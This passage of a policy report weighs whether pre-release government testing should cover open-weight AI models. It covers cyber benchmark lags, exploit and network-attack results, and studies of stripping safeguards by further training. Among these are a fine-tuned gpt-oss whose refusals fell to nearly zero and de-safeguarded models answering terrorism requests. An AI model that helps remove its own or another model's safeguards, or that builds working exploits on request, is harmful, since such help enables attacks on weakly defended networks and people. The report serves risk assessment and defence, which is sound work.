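| CAISI | May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | Average of leading models | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
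| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The estimated lags range from about three to eight months, and they do not consistently show open-weight models further behind on hacking than overall. Epoch AI's cyber lag is longer than its general one, whereas CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than overall. It is also unclear whether the cyber gap is closing. AISI's July result was a shorter lag than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025, but Epoch AI's October figure is close to the long end of AISI's new range.

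### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the British and American institutes published their first results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The release had unsettled investors who were counting on an American lead, but the institutes found K3 well behind the strongest closed models at hacking.

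One of their tests was Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader. The most serious outcome of an attack is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while K3 never achieved it.

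The second test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route through it.

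Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, came to a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found K3 much more reliable than earlier open-weight models over long attacks. On Irregular's hardest set of problems, K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

### Why the tests disagree

Some tests have become too easy to separate the best models. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition math problems and Mythos Preview 99.5%. On ExploitBench, the same two models scored 21.4% and 57.2% in a run before the one that included K3. An index that gives much weight to nearly solved tests will make two models look closer in hacking ability than they are.

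Public tests can also overstate the ability of a model trained on similar material, or even on the test's own questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI wrote itself. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The NSA's classified benchmark is also private, so it may well show a larger gap than the indexes that journalists and investors quote.

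Task length also matters, since GLM-5.2 did better on AISI's short tasks than in its long simulated attacks. AISI could not tell whether models stalled in the long attacks because they lacked a hacking skill or because they could not sustain a plan. It treated the long attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them.

AISI gave every model the same allowance of tokens, the units of text a model processes, but the cost of using them varied widely. A full run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 70 DeepSeek runs would therefore cost as much as one Opus run. Open-weight models would compare better at equal cost than they did in AISI's test, at least on tasks where repeated attempts help.

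Finally, the result depends on which closed models the testers include. Developers offer some of their strongest hacking models only to approved partners. In tests by the company Vals on simulated corporate networks, an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on average, while Daybreak, a restricted OpenAI model, completed 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The two did equally well on some tasks. This gap is much smaller than the one between K3 and the closed leaders in July, although Vals used different networks and the models followed multi-step instructions.

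Most of these comparisons measure what a model can do, which differs from what a user can get it to do. CAISI tested the closed models' abilities with their outer safeguards switched off, but an ordinary customer would encounter those safeguards. By contrast, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten attack-building tasks that CAISI used to test its willingness to help.

### What each threshold would cover

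Mythos Preview's capability is a natural place to set an absolute threshold, because concern about that model led to the June order. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months on cyber tasks, as Barry estimated, one would match it in October or November 2026. The threshold would cover that open-weight model and every later model at least as capable.

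Suppose the government instead covered only models within three months of the best closed one. The open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview would be six or seven months behind at release, so it would not qualify. Its successor in spring 2027 would match the closed models of autumn 2026 and would not qualify either. As long as the lag stayed above three months, open-weight models could acquire every dangerous ability that closed models had shown without ever counting as frontier.

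Officials could measure closeness in points rather than months. If the best open-weight model always equals the best closed model of six months earlier, the gap in points is whatever closed models gained in those six months. Open-weight models would then qualify when closed models were improving slowly and stop qualifying when they were improving fast. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap averaged 8 points between January and May 2026, but Mozilla counted 5 points on 1 September. A limit of 6 points would have covered the leading open-weight model on that day, but not a model at the average distance earlier in the year.

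Closed models have advanced again since then. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) recounts AISI's December report that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated network called Zero Energy in every completed run. Zero Energy had stronger defences than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted route for an attacker, although a configuration mistake made the task easier than AISI intended. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Under a relative threshold, this advance would move open-weight models further from coverage, even though they would be no less dangerous than before.

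A relative threshold might also leave the government with no open-weight models to review, even if the framework officially covered them. Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the leaders, would narrowly miss a three-month limit. Its developer, Moonshot, is also Chinese, and the framework relies on voluntary cooperation that American officials do not expect from Chinese laboratories. No American open-weight model was close enough to qualify either, as Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi.

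The dates in the Mythos example are uncertain because they assume that open-weight developers can match a sudden jump as quickly as they have followed steadier progress. AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict that they would do so. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, put Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the previous trend. If open-weight models stayed on the old trend, they would need an extra seven months and would match Mythos Preview in about May or June 2027. But in June, Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said that open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have abilities similar to Mythos's, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

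Some dangerous abilities already exist. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, and that each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. If an absolute threshold were defined as the ability to turn published fixes into attacks before users could update, GLM-5.3 would meet it while still trailing the closed leaders by half a year. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai had delayed publishing the weights to complete safety work.

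One difficulty with an absolute threshold is that whoever writes it has to specify a success rate and a budget as well as a task. K3 completed The Last Ones in July, so it would pass a test that required only one success. It would fail a test that required success in more than half of attempts, which the two best closed models would pass, with six and seven successes in ten. Neither rule is obviously right. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success, which is similar to a single attempt by the best closed models. Against a real company, though, failed attempts might alert the defenders, so repetition would help an attacker less.

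The second difficulty is that more and more models would pass a fixed threshold. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. A threshold fixed at the level of Mythos Preview could eventually cover modest models whose release would add little to the equally capable weights already in circulation. The NSA could raise the score over time, but raising it in step with the best closed models would make the threshold relative again.

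Sacks reads the June order as covering only models with a step-change in cyber capabilities, which is another possible test. Mythos Preview would pass it, since AISI counted it and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it had seen. For open-weight models, the result depends on the baseline. An open-weight model that follows the closed leaders will never qualify if the baseline is the best model of any kind. If the baseline is what people can already download, K3 might have qualified in July, because it reached step 17 of the simulated attack only a month after GLM-5.2 reached step 11. Even then, a series of smaller improvements could bring open-weight models to the level of Mythos Preview without any one release counting as a step-change.

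Comparing a new open-weight model with those already in circulation would fit marginal risk better than comparing it with closed models. Officials could combine this comparison with an absolute threshold and ask to see an open-weight model only if it had a named dangerous ability that no downloadable model already had. The rule would cover the first open-weight model to match Mythos Preview, however far ahead closed models were by then, and exempt later ones with the same ability. The June order does not prevent the NSA from setting the threshold this way or bind the agency to Sacks's reading.

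## What a review before release can achieve for a downloadable model

Bringing open-weight models into the review makes sense only if a test before release can change what happens afterwards. Supporters argue that it can, and that an early test matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some open-weight models will have dangerous capabilities.
2. Nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them.
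3. Users can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.
4. The period before release is therefore the last chance to act.
5. A government test in that period would find the capabilities that matter.

The first premise has some support, since GLM-5.3 has built working attacks on the Firefox browser. This doesn't establish whether such a model adds to the harm that existing tools allow. The other four premises are more complicated than they look.

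### Amodei's case for testing open and closed models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a broader version of this argument in a June 2026 essay. He compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they failed safety standards, according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. He proposed that third parties test every model above a certain computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated AI research. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models* reports that he wanted the government to be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model with unacceptable risks.

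In a statement that Anthropic published in late July, Amodei denied that the company had ever asked for a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Officials were reportedly considering such a ban, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting one to protect its business. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that a ban would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

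Amodei most feared that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, whether or not it published the weights, and ranked misuse second. Open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse, Amodei wrote, because developers can hardly apply safeguards to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. Amodei therefore asked for mandatory testing of "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed" for cyber risks, biological risks and the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend (alignment risk). The industry proposals that Amodei welcomed would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

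Biological weapons are central to Amodei's disagreement with the technology companies that signed an open letter supporting open weights. The companies argued that broad access to AI helps defenders, but Amodei thought biology might heavily favour attackers. A capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. He compared such an effort to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

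Amodei presented this as an unproven worry for tests to settle. Tests of a model can measure how much it would help an attacker with laboratory problems, but they can't show how long a vaccine would take, because that depends on factories, trials and regulators.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, because it sells access to closed models that compete with free ones. But Amodei's proposal would also bind Anthropic's models, and it goes well beyond the voluntary June order. In an August report in The Straits Times, Bloomberg called the exemption for open-weight models a setback for Amodei.

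### Withdrawing a model after release

Two of OpenAI's releases illustrate the second premise. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

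One objection is that the largest models are hard to copy and even harder to run. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Few people own equipment that can run such a model, so a government could still act against the data centres that host it, as NTIA noted.

Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, answers this objection in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He calls size a "logistics barrier" that falls as soon as someone with enough equipment hosts the model for others. A company in a permissive country could remove the safeguards and sell access to anyone. The barrier also weakens over time because developers keep fitting similar abilities into smaller models.

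Size therefore limits how many people can misuse a very large model at first and gives governments some influence over hosting companies, but it does not let anyone take the model back. The UK's AI Security Institute makes the same judgement about hacking, warning that open models' growing cyber skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder. This also affects Amodei's June proposal, because a regulator could block or reverse the release of a closed model but could only block the release of an open-weight one. For open-weight models, all of the protection would have to come from the test before publication.

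### Removing safeguards

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the third premise on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Before its release, they trained a copy further, rewarding it for answering unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities.

Outsiders do the same to models already released. Hadley's organisation put terrorism-related requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models fully refused 57% of the time. Two of them were downloadable models whose safeguards other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Two models are a small sample, and Hadley notes that removing safeguards can make a model perform worse, so a compliant answer is not always useful.

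*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises an objection based on closed models. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. If any model that customers can fine-tune has this weakness, restricting the publication of weights leaves much of the problem in place. Hadley's results also give the objection some support, because open models were not consistently less safe than closed ones. Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, did best.

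But only the developer of a closed model can respond, by checking the material customers submit or switching off the fine-tuning service. The objection is a good reason to test closed models too, as Amodei proposes, but it does not make the safeguards on a downloaded copy any more effective.

### Safeguards that survive further training

The third premise would weaken if developers could build safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Researchers measure this resistance by counting the training steps needed to remove a safeguard, where each step slightly adjusts the model's weights. Casper and colleagues found that even the best safeguards last only several hundred steps when researchers who did not design them attack them, although papers proposing new defences often report that they withstand thousands of harmful training examples.

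A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. For some models, they first removed biology documents that could be relevant to weapons. In the strictest version, an automatic filter removed about 8% of the documents used in the main stage of training. In another version, a second program rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored harmless ones. This rechecking used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

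The team then tried to train the knowledge back in. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences could. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Good training material may be harder to get, since the research dataset used in the attack and its companion sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker would need similar material on subjects that are actually dangerous, and nobody yet knows how difficult that would be to obtain.

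Filtering also fails if someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem, but no defence withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage needs the model less. The experiment was also limited because the models were small and performed well below the best of their size, and because the team measured their knowledge with multiple-choice questions about harmless proxies for dangerous facts.

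OpenAI's result with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company roughly halved the share of several biology datasets in the training material, yet the model did about as well in biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. This is compatible with O'Brien's result, because halving the share of those datasets still leaves the model many chances to learn the subject, whereas O'Brien's filter tried to remove the subject altogether.

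Hacking is a harder case than biology because the knowledge used to attack software is largely the same knowledge used to write and defend it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and Moonshot has since supplied some evidence. The company removed cyber material from the training text for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, and from the practice tasks used later in training, while trying to keep general coding skill. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

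Moonshot's test asked models to exploit recently discovered flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. A version trained with the cyber material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and a version trained without it solved 81.0%. The older Kimi K3 solved 33.3%, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. Much of its hacking ability seems to come from general improvement at programming and long tasks. Moonshot did not report what happens when someone later trains the filtered model on cyber material, which is what a reviewer would most want to know.

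Research in 2026 has improved the measurement of these defences more than the defences themselves. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of attacks, covering further training and direct changes to a model's internal processing, so researchers can compare safeguards fairly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes safeguards designed for open release as promising but at an early stage. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. For now the third premise holds for refusals, which users can remove at little cost, but it is weaker for specialised knowledge that a model never learned.

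### The last chance to act

One of the two objections to the fourth premise is that some of the best opportunities to add safeguards come long before release. A developer has to filter its data before training, and Casper and colleagues warn that a failed filter may become apparent only at the end of training, when the developer might have to train the whole model again. The August framework reportedly asks companies to submit models that are nearly finished. Filtering is the most durable safeguard available for an open-weight model, but by then it would also be the most expensive to add.

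Supporters can answer that a late test still affects earlier choices. If a company knows the government will test its model for dangerous biology before release, it has a reason to filter its training data a year in advance. This works only if developers know roughly what the test covers, and they cannot learn that from a framework that officials keep secret.

The other objection, which is correct, is that people can still reduce the harm after release. Software companies can repair flaws, and hosting companies can refuse customers who run stripped models on a large scale. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in technology that makes society resilient to biological and cyber threats. Such measures take time, and a test before release can give defenders an early start. The premise should therefore be narrowed to say that the period before release is the developer's last chance to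 decide who gets the model.

### What a test can find

The fifth premise depends on which model the testers examine. If they test only the version the developer intends to publish, they may learn little about the versions attackers will use. A model that refuses every dangerous question can look harmless until someone removes the refusals. Companies' own reports often leave out tests of such modified versions. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported training it to be harmful as a test before release.

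OpenAI ran a better test on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They then acted as that attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The further training made a substantial difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. On OpenAI's four internal tests, the altered model beat the company's closed o3 model by one point on one and trailed it on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices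 meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The further training did almost nothing to improve the model's hacking. The team trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In simulated networks, o3 and both versions of gpt-oss failed without hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon.

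According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field, even after the harmful training. OpenAI then published the weights.

Attackers may later get more out of a model than testers did before its release. Wallace and colleagues say that they used fairly little training material and basic supporting software, so they may have underestimated what the model could do. New tools that didn't exist at the time of testing can also make old weights more useful. A closed model has the same problem, but its developer can test it again and withdraw it if necessary.

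A test can still be useful without predicting every improvement. If a well-funded team using the developer's own methods cannot bring a model close to a dangerous level, most attackers probably cannot either. The result is less reassuring the closer the model comes to that level. Reviewers would therefore need a safety margin for open-weight models, and might sensibly set a lower capability limit for them than for closed models.

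The hacking result may also be out of date. If gpt-oss failed mainly because it could not manage long tasks, training it on hacking was unlikely to help much. The best models of 2026 handle long tasks far better, so the same training might help them more. Moonshot's comparison suggests this, since cyber material raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points. A government could not safely assume from the 2025 study that harmful training adds little to a model's hacking ability.

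Wallace and colleagues recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well as the increase, because a series of small increases could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

### How the procedure would have to change

The existing procedure does not fit this kind of test well. The June order does not mention what a model could do after someone modifies it. Biden's 2023 definition included models that users could easily modify to show a dangerous ability. The NSA could adopt the same approach by applying its threshold to the highest score testers reach after removing the safeguards and training the model further.

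For such testing, the testers would need either the weights or a service that lets them change the model freely. A connection to the developer's servers would not be enough by itself, and the text the White House published provides only for "access". An open-weight developer should worry less than a closed one about handing over the weights, because it plans to publish them anyway, but it would still want to prevent a leak before it had finished its own checks.

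The government would also need the staff and computers to do this work. OpenAI's team relied on the company's own training system, which few agencies could match. It might be more practical for the developer to run the harmful training and report the results, and for CAISI to repeat part of it on the weights. Smaller open-weight developers might be unable to afford even that, which is one reason to limit the requirement to the most capable models. Hadley asks only that laboratories try to strip their own safeguards before releasing frontier weights and publish the results. Hadley knew of no laboratory that had done so for a major release, but OpenAI did much of this with gpt-oss.

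Timing is another problem, because the government's 30 days end when the developer releases a model to trusted partners. A closed model can stay with those partners for months while they repair their systems. An open-weight release has no such stage unless the developer creates one, and that stage ends permanently when the weights go online. For open-weight models, officials would do better to count the 30 days back from the publication of the weights, and to ask the developer to give partners access through a hosted service before then.

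Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows that a gap between opening a hosted service and releasing the weights is practical. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gave a release date for the weights 11 days after the hosted service opened. That left the British and American institutes time to test the model, and they found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

The case also shows that testers can do little in a week through someone else's service. UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark. They did not report trying to train the model further. The interval also gave defenders no head start over attackers, because Moonshot opened the service to the public rather than only to selected partners.

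A larger gap is that the cyber benchmark covers only hacking. In OpenAI's study, harmful training raised the model's scores much more in biology than in hacking, so the review would miss the field in which modification mattered most, as well as the misuse danger that Amodei fears most. Officials could add CAISI's biological and chemical tests to the review of open-weight models, but they would have to amend the order or run the tests under CAISI's own agreements.

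Officials would also have to decide what counts as a new model. Casper and colleagues describe how different people, sometimes in different countries, often modify an open-weight model over many rounds. A company could take a published model that scored below the threshold, train it further and release a version that scored above it. A review that applied only to the original developer would not cover the second version. Testing every variant would be impossible, since thousands exist, so a workable rule might cover only substantial further training by a company with large computing resources.

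### What could follow a bad result

Section 3 gives the testers no power to stop a model's release, even if they find that users could easily turn it into an effective hacking tool. The developer decides how to respond to such a finding.

The developer could delay the release. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model indefinitely in July 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed to run more safety tests, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*. OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month. A delay helps if somebody uses the time, for example to retest the model or repair vulnerable software, but it achieves less if a competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime.

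Removing dangerous material from the training data and retraining the model would last longer, but could cost much of the original training budget. Evidence so far suggests this would work better for specialised biology than for hacking. The developer would also have to submit the retrained model for another test, because a filter can miss some of the material and the model may partly reconstruct what the developer removed.

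Staged access would let the developer keep control of the model for longer. The developer could first offer it through a hosted service, watch how people misuse it and decide later whether to publish the weights. Some engineers hope for options between hosted and open release. One is to keep part of the model on the developer's servers, but attackers have reconstructed small missing parts. Another is to encrypt the weights so that people can run the model only with the developer's help, but Casper and colleagues report that current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. So in practice, a staged release of a frontier model has to start with a hosted service.

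A developer might also publish a weaker model and keep its strongest one closed, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini. Users could still run the weaker model privately and adapt it. The benefit depends on how much weaker the published model is. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the "absolute frontier" would still allow a downloadable model to match the best closed hacking models. Hadley goes further and suggests a controlled release, or none at all, when a model is highly capable and its safeguards can be removed.

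Finally, the government could warn defenders, which is the only response that does not require the developer to change its plans. If testers learned that a model could find flaws in widely used software, then before the weights went online, the clearinghouse set up under the June order could report those flaws to the companies able to fix them. Some organisations would install the patches too late, and published patches can help attackers, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. A few weeks' warning could still protect many systems, but it would do little against a new pathogen if Amodei is right that a defence takes years.

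The order's limits on use and disclosure would also need an exception that allows officials to warn a hospital or a software company about a danger, even if the developer would prefer to announce its model first.

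## Marginal risk and the benefits of open release

Even if a test before release works, it may not be worth running on open-weight models. Opponents of including them in a review argue that these models add little to existing dangers and bring large benefits, and that small developers would bear much of the cost. Some also point out that the most striking incident of 2026 involved closed models.

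### The July letter and its signatories

The best-known defence of open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter Nvidia published on 24 July while officials were considering a ban on Chinese models. In it, 25 companies and other organisations urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted the letter in his first post on X, writing that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models".

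None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI, which do, signed over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's business helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI, which were both preparing to go public, earn most of their revenue by selling access to closed ones. OpenAI is an exception, although it has also published weights of its own.

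The signatories wrote before officials finished the August framework and did not discuss government testing before release. They conceded that open models carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the weights. They opposed prohibition but favoured "rigorous benchmarking and evaluation". A company could therefore sign the letter and support a voluntary test of the strongest open-weight models.

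In November 2026 the Cato Institute argued that the greater danger at present was the harm to innovation and liberty if the government restricted the industry or favoured one kind of model over another. This is a good argument against banning open weights, but a weaker one for exempting them from review, because a review that covers only closed models also treats the two kinds differently.

### Six steps for judging marginal risk

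The idea of marginal risk in its present form owes most to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted a method that computer security specialists use to analyse threats. Their version has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
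3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six studies could not show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong.

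They then worked through two examples. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that automatically finds security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on an ordinary laptop, and such images had already harmed real people. The second example is evidence against the claim that open models in general add little risk.

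Moonshot's Kimi K3 is better at hacking than any model that existed in 2024. The threat in step 1 might be a criminal of modest skill who has got into a small company's network and directs K3 to take over the rest of it. For step 2, the criminal already has free attack software such as Metasploit, and could also try a closed model. Four publicly released closed models completed The Last Ones, the simulated corporate attack, before K3 did, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The defences in step 3 include layered security, rewards for people who report flaws, and the closed models' own safeguards.

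The answer to step 4 depends on which models K3 is compared with. K3 got further through the simulated attack than GLM-5.2, so it clearly added to the capabilities people could download. Closed models got further still, but the institutes tested them without their outer safeguards. The better those safeguards work, the more K3 gives criminals that they could not easily get elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues doubted that closed developers could reliably spot this kind of misuse, since a person looking for flaws in software may be trying to repair it.

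In step 5, large software companies can search their own code with stronger closed models, but the organisations whose small, weakly defended networks K3 could attack have much less capacity to do so. Step 6 has to include the limits of the test, such as the lack of active defenders.

On this evidence, K3 added some risk for badly defended networks and much less for well-protected software, since it never fully exploited any of the browser flaws in the institutes' other test. The low rating from 2024 also depended on two assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Early access helps preserve the defenders' advantage, at least for trusted partners, but the assumption about the balance is much less secure after Mythos Preview.

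### Two tests of the added risk

The start-up AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, has supplied evidence for the view that open models add little risk. After Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave the faulty code behind two of Anthropic's showcase examples to small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight models tested on a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system found it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Results varied sharply on a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b identified the whole flaw, while one of Alibaba's Qwen models classified the code as robust.

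Fort had isolated the relevant code in advance, so the models did not have to search a very large program for it. The models were also poor at recognising safe code. When AISLE gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD code, three reported a flaw in all three attempts, and only gpt-oss-120b was right every time.

The other models also did not build a working attack. Mythos Preview's attack on FreeBSD needed more than 1,000 bytes of data, but the flaw let in only about 304 at a time, so Mythos split the attack across 15 requests. None of the other models proposed this when Fort described the problem to them. Several proposed alternatives, which Fort did not test.

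Ho drew a similar line between finding flaws and exploiting them. In May 2026, after Mythos Preview's release, serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 262% above their 2025 level, but those organisations had also begun spending far more on the search. In curl, heavily checked data-transfer software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. An open-weight model that only finds flaws may therefore add little to the risk, but one that reliably turns them into attacks would add much more. A threshold for review should focus on that ability.

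The best evidence in biology comes from a randomized experiment, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

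Four people in the AI group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Its members also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

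Opponents of review can fairly cite this trial as evidence against the idea that a chatbot turns a beginner into a virologist. But only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could not rule out a substantial effect. It also tested only novices, and a trained biologist might benefit more or less.

The trial used closed models with their developers' safety filters turned off, so they resembled downloaded models stripped of their safeguards. If open-weight models lag closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in general ability, comparable open-weight models were available by about spring 2026. The trial suggests that those releases gave novices modest help at most, but it cannot show whether the same is true of the much stronger models that followed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers had already added safeguards because they could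 not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

### How small increases add up

The main reply to the marginal-risk argument is that small increases accumulate. If each new open-weight model raised the chance of a serious attack by 5%, reviewers who compared each model only with the one before would find nothing alarming, but the chance would double after 15 releases. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends setting a tolerable level of risk first, then measuring each increase against it.

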